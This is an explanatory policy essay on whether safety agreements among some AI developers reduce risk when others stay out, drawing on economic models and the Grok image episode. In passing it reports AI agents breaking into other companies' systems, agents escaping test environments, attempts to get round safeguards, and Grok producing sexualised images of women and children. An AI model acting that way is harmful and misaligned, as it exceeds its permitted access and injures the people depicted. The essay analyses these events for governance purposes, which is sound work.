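# Whether safety agreements among some AI developers reduce risk when others stay out

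## What a partial coalition is and who has stayed out

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed a series of safety agreements, some with governments and some only with each other. They promise things like testing their models for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders check their work, or warning one another about new threats. No agreement so far has included every company that matters. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about whether an agreement that some developers ignore makes advanced AI less dangerous, changes nothing, or makes matters worse.

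The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and a group of technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is an example of a partial coalition. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The companies behind it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They promised layers of checks on their models, from internal monitoring to outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). No Chinese developer took part, although the idea came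 out of a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before.

People judge such a pact differently because the developers who stay out matter more for some risks than for others. Shortly before the lunch, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. If better controls at OpenAI prevent another break-in, the would-be victim benefits whether or not a laboratory in Hangzhou has signed the pact. But someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack can choose the developer with the fewest safeguards, which may well be one that stayed out.

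### Coalitions, holdouts and coverage

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A partial coalition is a group of frontier developers with a shared safety agreement that at least one important developer has not joined.

A holdout is a developer that could affect the risk an agreement addresses but has not joined. A company that makes only image generators can therefore be a holdout from an agreement on labelling AI-made pictures, but hardly from one on biological weapons. The term does not imply blame, because developers stay out for different reasons. Some refuse to join, while others never had the chance to shape the terms. When the first White House commitments appeared, the political economist Victor Menaldo complained to NPR (2023) that newcomers "don't have a say" and that established firms can bend the rules to suit themselves.

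Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that falls under the agreement. That activity may be training frontier models, deploying them or using them, and coverage can differ a good deal depending on which is counted. Suppose four developers do 90 percent of the world's frontier training, and a fifth trains much less but offers its model as a free download and so reaches 40 percent of users. If the four agree to test their models during training, the agreement covers 90 percent of the relevant activity. If they agree to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, it covers 60 percent, and the people most likely to make such requests can move to the fifth developer.

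An agreement's terms can limit its coverage further. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the best one the company has already produced. A leading company could therefore release a new model slightly weaker than its own best without those promises applying, even if that model were stronger than anything a smaller signatory had. The promises would apply to the smaller company's next model if it were the most powerful that company had produced.

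### Who has signed what

The table gives the five agreements that matter most here.

| Agreement | Date | Members | Notable absentees at the time | What members promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Joined September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. Joined July 2024: Apple | xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | Test major models before release, share information on risks, guard unreleased models against theft, develop labels for AI-made audio and images |
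| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI. Joined 2024: Amazon, Meta | xAI, all Chinese developers | Pool safety research and exchange information on threats |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Joined by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Apple | Publish a safety framework; withhold a model whose severe risks they cannot bring below a threshold |
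| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a number of smaller firms. xAI signed the safety and security chapter only | Meta (refused), all Chinese developers | Document models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers | Internal controls, independent audits, board oversight, regular meetings on standards |

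Two of these coalitions grew after their launch. The White House began with the seven companies named in GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge*, and an official said then that others would be welcome. McKay reported in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* that eight more joined within two months. Apple joined the next summer, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). That announcement describes the earlier fifteen as "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. The Seoul commitments, which Britain and South Korea brokered, had a wider reach from the start. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including Zhipu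 from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Two of the four that joined later were also Chinese, as MLex (2025) noted.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in every row. Meta is missing only from the EU Code, and Microsoft and Amazon are missing only from the 2026 Accord. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make some of China's strongest models, appear in none of the rows, though Chinese companies have made their own safety commitments in China.

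Whether a company signs a safety agreement is an imperfect guide to what it does. The Seoul signatories' main promise was to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities in a company's models to the safeguards it must then put in place. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in late 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon had each published one. Mistral AI, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories had yet to do so. Microsoft and Amazon are the best-known American companies to stay out of the 2026 Accord, but their absence may matter less than it seems because they already had written safety policies. The Chinese companies' participation in the Seoul agreement may also have mattered less than it seemed.

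A company that stays out of the EU Code escapes far less than one that stays out of a purely voluntary pact, because the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market whether or not their makers sign the Code. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it still has to obey the Act. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

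### Sharing information, adopting safeguards, slowing down

What a holdout can spoil depends on what the members have promised to do.

Promises to share information suffer least when some developers stay out. In 2023 the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week. If one member discovers a new trick that makes chatbots ignore their safety training, the other members can defend against it whatever outsiders do. Members don't learn what a holdout knows, and the holdout's users stay exposed to tricks that members can already block. But sharing this information is a small burden on members, so a company gains little by staying out.

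Most of what companies have signed are promises to adopt safety practices. A holdout can sometimes undermine these practices out of proportion to its size. For example, companies promised the White House that they would develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images. If every generator marked its output, viewers could treat an unmarked picture as probably genuine. But if one popular generator leaves out the mark, viewers can infer very little from a missing mark, even when every member has kept its word. Other practices are less dependent on full participation. A company that stops its own agents from leaving a test environment removes that particular hazard regardless of what its competitors do.

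If a developer promises to slow down and spends an extra six months on safety work before training its next model, rivals outside the agreement get six more months to catch up. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how far behind those rivals are and what they do with the time. None of the five agreements commits its members to a slower pace. The Seoul agreement comes closest because its signatories said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep severe risks below a threshold. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments, and a company that believes it is below its threshold can develop models as fast as it likes.

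Before the 2026 Accord, several technology executives had publicly suggested pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the accord's text, presents the summit as a response to those suggestions, but the executives promised audits and meetings rather than a slowdown. The record of existing agreements is therefore evidence about shared information and shared safeguards, and at best indirect evidence about how a partial slowdown would go.

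### Less risk than what?

Much of the disagreement about partial coalitions comes from people comparing them with different things. There are three obvious baselines.

The most modest baseline for judging the Accord is no agreement at all, under which the companies would still have done some safety work. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already put several of the Accord's practices in place before they signed. They were also under public pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The companies might therefore have adopted some of the remaining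 practices anyway. The Accord's effect is only what it added, which nobody has measured and which could be small.

Almost any partial coalition looks poor compared with a full agreement that has the same promises but includes every important developer. That comparison is fair if the full agreement was achievable, but otherwise it mostly describes what the coalition is missing.

The remaining baseline is binding law, with inspectors and penalties. Supporters of voluntary commitments often refer to it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the signatories of the 2026 Accord granted that it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time. Law can also be partial, since an American statute would cover Microsoft and Amazon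 but not a Chinese company training a model in China.

The reactions to the Accord show how easily people mix up the baselines. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down among the signatories, stressed that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim of mission accomplished. Amodei seems to have been comparing the Accord with something stronger that might follow, and Sacks with the disorder that came before, so both could be right. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, made both comparisons in 2024 when he welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step forward and added that governments would have to accompany them with regulation.

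People can seem to disagree about a partial agreement when they are only comparing it with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious AI disaster over some period is 10 percent with no agreement, 8 percent with a partial one and 3 percent under binding law. Someone who compares the partial agreement with no agreement will say it cuts the risk by two points, while someone who compares it with binding law will say it leaves the risk five points higher than it need be.

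They do differ if the agreement changes the odds of getting the law. If legislators have an even chance of passing it when companies sign nothing, the average risk is half of 10 plus half of 3, or 6.5 percent. If the agreement persuades some legislators that the problem is in hand, and the chance of a law drops to 30 percent, the average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8, which is also 6.5 percent, so the agreement has no net benefit. If the agreement instead gives legislators a text to copy, and the chance of a law rises to 60 percent, the average falls to 5 percent. Even if companies keep their promises equally well in both cases, the agreement's value can depend on how it affects the chance of a law. A similar calculation applies to the chance that holdouts will eventually join.

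### The claims on each side

People who favour partial coalitions make three main claims. If the leading developers slow down together, dangerous capabilities arrive later and safety researchers have more time to prepare. When companies adopt safety practices voluntarily, legislators have tested practices to write into law. Members can also show that a safeguard works without being too burdensome, which makes it easier for outsiders to copy and harder for them to refuse.

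Critics respond with three arguments of their own. Members that slow down or give up business may lose ground to less careful developers. The public and the government may think risk has fallen more than it has and become less vigilant. And an agreement that a president has signed, but that lets companies keep competing at full speed, may make the race itself look respectable.

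## Which risks are set by the least careful developer and which by the leader

A coalition that leaves one developer out may achieve most of its goal or almost none of it, depending on how the developers' separate efforts combine. Economists studied this problem in other fields before AI companies faced it. They treat this kind of safety as a public good, which means that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

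### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that a community's supply of a public good was simply the sum of what its members contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer set out two other possibilities. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the efforts of n members, and X is the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. The rules are then:

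- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Another economist, Hal Varian, illustrates them with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the builders all strengthen one wall, the city's safety depends on their combined effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

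Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* sorts problems between countries in the same way. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of that work gives examples. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of countries' efforts, so it can go ahead without a small country like Monaco. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because every country has to get rid of the disease. One country could protect all the others by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Many real cases fall in between. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contributions matter more than the others but don't alone determine the outcome.

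The rules also affect how hard each member tries. In Varian's model, a member who values success at v and spends c on each unit of effort keeps adding effort until another unit would improve the odds too little to be worth c. The higher the ratio of v to c, the more effort the member is willing to make. Under the sum rule, the member with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the rest free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so the member with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

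Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest links. He showed that voluntary effort falls short of the ideal by the least under the weakest-link rule, by more under the sum rule, and by the most under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in tests with volunteers. But the hopeful result depends on the members having similar interests. Varian calculates that identical members will voluntarily do as much as is best for the group. A developer that finds safeguards unusually expensive, or expects to bear little of the damage from an attack, will do less. Varian also finds that when costs differ, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because any newcomer may be the new weakest link.

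In Varian's model, members care only about the shared outcome. Real companies also have to answer to customers and courts for what their own products did, which gives them a reason to be more careful than the least careful developer.

### Accidents at separate companies

Accidents that begin inside one company, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, come closest to the sum rule.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If four of the developers halve their risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.98), or 5.9 percent. If the fifth did the same, it would fall to 4.9 percent. An agreement among four of the five developers therefore achieves about four-fifths of the reduction that a full agreement would.

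A reckless holdout raises the total risk but only slightly reduces the benefit of the members' precautions. If the fifth developer's risk is 6 percent, those precautions lower the overall risk from 13.3 percent to 9.7 percent, a cut of 3.6 percentage points. If the fifth developer's risk is 2 percent, like everyone else's before the precautions, the cut is 3.7 points.

The effect of a partial agreement depends a lot on whether the developers' accidents are independent. If all five developers rely on the same faulty monitoring software, they may all have an accident in the same year. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, the chance of at least one accident starts at only 2 percent and stays there after four of them replace the software, because the fifth still uses it. The replacements would reduce the number of accidents in a bad year, which helps if each accident does limited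 damage but helps very little if one would be a catastrophe.

Members of a safety agreement can probably reduce their own accident risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods. An agreement that got its members to use those methods would reduce this kind of risk even if other developers stayed out.

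### Misuse by someone who can choose a model

When a criminal can choose among models, the safeguard that matters is the weakest one on any model capable enough for the job. In Hirshleifer's notation, X is still a minimum, but only over the developers whose models are that capable. For example, a chatbot that will answer any question is not a weak link for chemical weapons if it can't do the chemistry.

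Suppose four developers block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a fifth, with an equally capable model, blocks 20 percent. The four then improve their safeguards to block 99 percent. The table shows how often a dangerous request succeeds for different kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a developer at random | 20% | 16.8% |
| Tries the same request once with all five | 83.7% | 80.8% |
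| Goes straight to the fifth developer | 80% | 80% |

The four companies have cut their safeguards' failures by four-fifths, which may have been difficult and expensive, but this doesn't lower the chance of success for an attacker who knows about the fifth developer. If the fifth company raised its safeguards' success rate from 20 percent to a mediocre 60 percent, that attacker's chance of success would halve, from 80 percent to 40.

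The members' improvement would matter much more if the fifth developer's model could not do what the attacker wanted. An attacker facing only the 95 percent safeguards has an even chance of getting through after about 14 independent attempts. At 99 percent it takes about 69, which gives a company far more opportunity to notice the attacker and close the account. A coalition of the leaders can therefore control a new kind of misuse as long as only its members' models make it possible. Once a holdout's model reaches the same level, the coalition's safeguards reduce the risk much less.

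If the holdout offers its model as a free download, joining a coalition later may not help much either. The 19th (2024), reporting on sexual deepfakes, found that it can be hard to remove abusive material from open models because so many people have already copied them. Those copies remain available even if the developer makes its next model safer.

### Dangers that appear first in the most capable system

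Some dangers depend on an ability that no existing model has, such as doing most of the work of building a more powerful successor. The leading developer will normally face such a danger first. At that point, its precautions matter more than anyone else's, and poor controls at a company a year behind do not matter yet. An agreement between two or three leaders could therefore cover all of this risk when it first appears, even if dozens of other developers have not signed.

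People disagree about what happens after that day. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats superintelligence, by which it means AI far more capable than people, as a weakest-link danger. In its view, a single careless project outside an agreement would be enough to cancel out the caution of everyone inside it, and if the leading country stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

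Others could reply that not every developer would have to face the danger afresh. The first to get past it safely might publish the methods it used, or its system might help defend against a badly made one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four developers will reach the dangerous level one after another, and that each has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster when it does. The chance of at least one disaster is 34 percent. If the leader cuts its own chance to 2 percent through greater care, and the other three learn nothing from it, the total falls only to 29 percent. If the other three copy its methods and also reach 2 percent, the total falls to 8 percent. The leader does the same work in both cases, so most of the reduction in the second case comes from the others copying its methods.

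The MIRI team thinks partial adoption can work, but only if the coalition stops outsiders from reaching the dangerous level. It proposes doing this by controlling computer chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design nearly all the advanced chips for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A coalition of the countries that control these steps could refuse to supply outsiders and monitor existing large computing clusters. Holdouts would then lack the means to build the dangerous system, even if they were as careless as before.

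This shows that a weakest-link problem does not always need universal agreement. But the team's coalition, though partial, would include both the United States and China, and it could impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or destroy equipment. Voluntary promises among American companies do not include China or carry any such powers. The team also concedes that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so control over chips would become less effective the longer governments waited to use it.

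### Research and defence

Safety research comes closest to being a best-shot good. If one developer publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, every other developer can use it, including those that have signed no agreement, and holdouts can't make it less useful to the rest. Hirshleifer expected best-shot goods to be in especially short supply because everyone hopes somebody else will pay for them. A small coalition can help by sharing the cost among its members, and it loses little if outsiders don't contribute.

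But a published method protects nobody until developers adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for stronger incentives and accountability because better methods alone are "not enough" to close the gap between what researchers know how to do and what companies do. Discovering a safeguard can follow the best-shot rule while using it follows the sum or weakest-link rule. One company's research may therefore prevent many accidents at other careful companies but do very little to stop an attacker who has found a developer that ignores that research.

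The risk of cyberattacks depends on both the least careful developer and the leader, because attackers benefit from the least protected capable model, while defenders benefit from the best model they can get, which may be able to find flaws in their software before an attacker does. Varian's paper has a simple model of such a contest, in which the chance that a system fails depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps attacking.

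A holdout's unguarded model makes attacks cheaper, while a leader's model can make defence cheaper. Suppose a defender pays 1 per unit of effort to protect something worth 10, and an attacker pays 1 per unit for a prize worth 5. In this example, the attacker gives up when its ratio of cost to value is higher than the defender's. The attacker's ratio is 0.2 and the defender's is 0.1, so the attacker gives up. If an unguarded model cuts the attacker's cost to 0.4, its ratio falls to 0.08 and it attacks. If a better defensive tool then cuts the defender's cost to 0.7, the defender's ratio falls to 0.07 and the attacker gives up again.

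A coalition that slows down everything its leading members do may delay defensive tools as well as dangerous abilities, even though attackers can still use a holdout's model. An agreement could avoid some of this problem by slowing a model's general release while giving defenders early access. That would not help if the slowdown prevented members from building the model at all. It also would not help an organisation that was warned about a flaw and did not fix it, since attackers can exploit whichever flaw an organisation is slowest to repair.

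### The Grok images of January 2026

Sexualised images made with xAI's Grok chatbot test the weakest-link argument in practice, because other developers had made commitments about this kind of abuse more than a year earlier.

In April 2024 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and two smaller companies promised to build protections for children into their generative AI. Thorn (2024), a child-safety nonprofit that helped organise the agreement, did not list xAI among them. That September the White House (2024) announced commitments on sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models repeatedly for such abuse and, "when appropriate", to remove nude images from their training data. They and the data provider Common Crawl also promised to obtain that data responsibly. Google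 and Meta reported other measures but did not make these promises. The announcement did not mention xAI.

In late December 2025, users of xAI's social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and put the number of sexualised images at just over three million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample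 of 20,000 images and estimated from this that Grok had produced more than 23,000 of them.

The signatories' safeguards did not protect these victims, as the weakest-link rule predicts. X restricted image generation to some paying users on 8 January and then said it would refuse requests to put real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that about half of Grok's sampled images showed people in minimal attire around the end of December. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 percent. As the rule also predicts, X's own safeguards, though late and incomplete, made a difference that further promises by Anthropic or Microsoft could not have made.

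Grok was not the least protected tool before the scandal. Specialised "nudify" apps already existed, and The 19th reported in 2024 that San Francisco's authorities were suing sixteen of them. If the least protected tool determined the amount of harm, adding Grok would have changed very little. But Grok added convenience and an enormous audience. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more still images, though the two are not directly comparable.

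Most people who used Grok this way probably did so because it was at hand and easy to use, not because they were determined criminals who had compared every image generator's safeguards. The harm from such casual misuse depends on how well protected the popular products are, with each counting roughly in proportion to its users, which is closer to a weighted sum than to a minimum. A coalition that covers most users can therefore prevent most casual abuse, though someone set on making such an image can still find a way. AI Forensics found that after the restrictions on X, users could still get far more explicit pictures from Grok's own app and website.

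The list of signatories also explains less than it first seems to. xAI was missing from both 2024 developer agreements, but Google and Meta were missing from one of them. The 19th reported that X, then separate from xAI, had signed another set of principles against image-based sexual abuse. xAI had since signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* points out that this chapter commits companies to identify risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. By January 2026, xAI had stayed out of some agreements on the problem and joined another. The least careful developer can therefore be inside a coalition, if it signs without putting adequate safeguards in place.

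It is also unclear whether the September promises would have prevented the scandal if xAI had made them. A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images if xAI had done so. Filtering may have prevented nude images, but it is less clear that it would have prevented images of people in bikinis and underwear, which were part of the problem, because a model can learn what those look like from ordinary photographs. Testing Grok thoroughly with abusive requests would probably have been more useful, since people were making those requests openly on X.

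Pressure from outside the agreements may have done more. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations before X tightened its rules, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of the public outcry. The European Union later banned AI nudification tools, effective December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce its existing ones.

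### Which coalition suits which risk

There is no single answer to whether an agreement among some developers reduces risk. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that AI safety needs broad cooperation, but that cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. The balance between the two depends on the type of danger.

| Risk | Whose precautions matter most | Suitable coalition |
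|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | Every developer's, added together | Whoever is willing, starting with those that have the most risk to remove |
| Misuse by determined attackers | The least protected developer with a capable enough model | Every developer above that level, or a group that can restrict the others |
| Casual misuse | Those of the most popular products | The companies with most of the users |
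| A new danger at the frontier | The leader's at first, then each follower's | The few leaders, with a way to pass on or enforce their methods |
| A missing safety technique | The most successful researcher's | One developer, or a few that share the cost and publish |
| Cyberattack and defence | The least protected developer's and the best defender's | Developers that restrict attackers while giving defenders early access |

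A modest standard that every capable developer accepts can do more to prevent determined misuse than an excellent one that only most accept. A coalition that cannot get everyone to join may do better to recruit companies that holdouts depend on. The MIRI team would recruit chipmakers. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher interviewed by The 19th, suggests using payment processors, search engines and the companies that register web addresses against nudify apps. Cash App and Square had already said that they would restrict payments to businesses producing abusive images. Such companies can make a holdout's service harder to find or run even if the holdout never agrees to the standard.

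By this standard, the audits and internal controls in the White House Accord of September 2026 could reduce accidents at its members and help with new dangers at the frontier, and xAI's signature matters for casual misuse. The Accord can do much less about an attacker willing to use a capable model from a company that stayed out. Nvidia has signed, but the members promised to check their own systems, not to limit who can buy Nvidia's chips.

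## How outsiders respond when members hold back

When members of a coalition give up something risky, outsiders may do more of it. Leakage is the part of a coalition's risk reduction that outsiders undo in this way. If members cut risk by R and outsiders undo a share λ of the cut, then:

net reduction = R(1 − λ)

Suppose members abandon an activity that carries 10 units of risk, and 40 percent of the activity moves to outsiders, whose version is three times as hazardous. The outsiders add 0.4 × 3 × 10 = 12 units, so λ, the ratio of risk added to risk removed, is 1.2 and total risk rises by 2 units. If only 20 percent moves, the outsiders add 6 units, λ is 0.6 and total risk falls by 4 units. At this level of hazard, the agreement increases total risk if more than a third of the activity moves.

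If outsiders hold back too, λ is negative and total risk falls by more than R.

A company that monitors its own agents more closely leaves little business for rivals to take over, but one that withdraws a popular product or delays its next model may leave them a lot.

### Why outsiders speed up or slow down

Customers who lose a service may switch to an outsider, giving it more money to spend on its next model. An outsider that had little hope of catching the leaders may also decide that it can now take the lead. But some outsiders may be racing only because they fear being left behind, and they can slow down if the leaders do. Others rely on the leaders' ideas, either by copying published methods or through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. When the leaders produce less to copy, these developers have to slow down.

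Economists call two parties' efforts strategic substitutes if more effort by one leads to less by the other, and strategic complements if it leads to more. λ is positive if members' and outsiders' restraint are substitutes and negative if they are complements.

The classic warning about substitutes comes from environmental economics. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, examines what happens when one country cuts its pollution further than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out the model, in which each country gains B(q) from the total reduction q and pays C(qᵢ) for its own share. Each extra tonne of reduction is worth less than the one before. So when one country cuts more, the other's last few tonnes are no longer worth their cost, and it cuts less.

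The size of that response depends on how fast the value of each extra tonne cut falls and its cost rises. If each extra tonne lowers the value of the next by 1 and raises its cost by 1, the second country undoes half of the first country's extra effort, and λ is 0.5. Under Brandt's standard assumptions about costs and benefits, the second country never undoes all of it. Hoel nevertheless found that a unilateral cut could raise total emissions when the countries later negotiate a treaty and the early cut makes it weaker.

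AI developers can differ widely in how carefully they do the same thing, whereas a tonne of a global pollutant does the same damage whoever emits it. If outsiders replace half of what members give up, as in the example above, and are three times as hazardous as members, λ is 1.5 even without any treaty talks.

Brandt also describes a case in which restraint spreads. In it, one country privately discovers that cutting pollution is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere. When that country makes a large cut, others infer that cutting is cheap for them too, and they cut more. But the country that goes first is usually the one most optimistic that others will follow, so it is likely to be disappointed.

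Competition for customers can also make one firm's restraint encourage another's. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose advances raise the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one example, the firms split a market according to how advanced their technology is. A firm's percentage gain from advancing is β + γ times its rival's share of the market, where β is the value of better technology in itself and γ is how strongly customers favour the better product. The firm stops when the rate of disaster risk exceeds that gain. With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, a firm that is level with its rival carries on until the risk reaches 0.8. If the rival has fallen behind and holds only 20 percent of the market, the firm stops at 0.5, because there are fewer customers left to take.

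A small outsider has nearly the whole market left to take, so under the same formula it has a strong reason to advance at first and a weaker one as it catches up. The two economists also assume, without testing it, that advances are complements, meaning that a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less worthwhile.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. This is one of the paper's reasons for rejecting the view, common among people who favour racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a country that slows down should make its opponents somewhat less likely to race.

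### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

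The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

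s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers it to 60 percent.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If skill also matters enough, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

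More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. In the last case, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 under full enmity and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

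### Four teams out of five

Armstrong and colleagues prove these results for teams that each act alone. They recommend merging teams but do not model a group that acts together against an outsider. The figures below come from applying their rules to that case and are not findings from the paper.

In an example with five teams, μ and e both equal 1 and the teams have no knowledge of capability. Four teams agree on one safety level and count a win for any member as a win for all, while the fifth acts alone. Each side tries to maximize its chance of winning without a disaster. If the members' safety level exceeds the outsider's by d, the outsider wins with probability d + (1 − d⁵)/5.

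| Case | Members' safety | Outsider's safety | Outsider wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |
| Members choose together, outsider responds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | 48% |
| Members take every precaution, outsider responds | 1 | 0.61 | 59% | 23% |
| Members take every precaution, outsider doesn't change | 1 | 0.20 | 93% | 75% |
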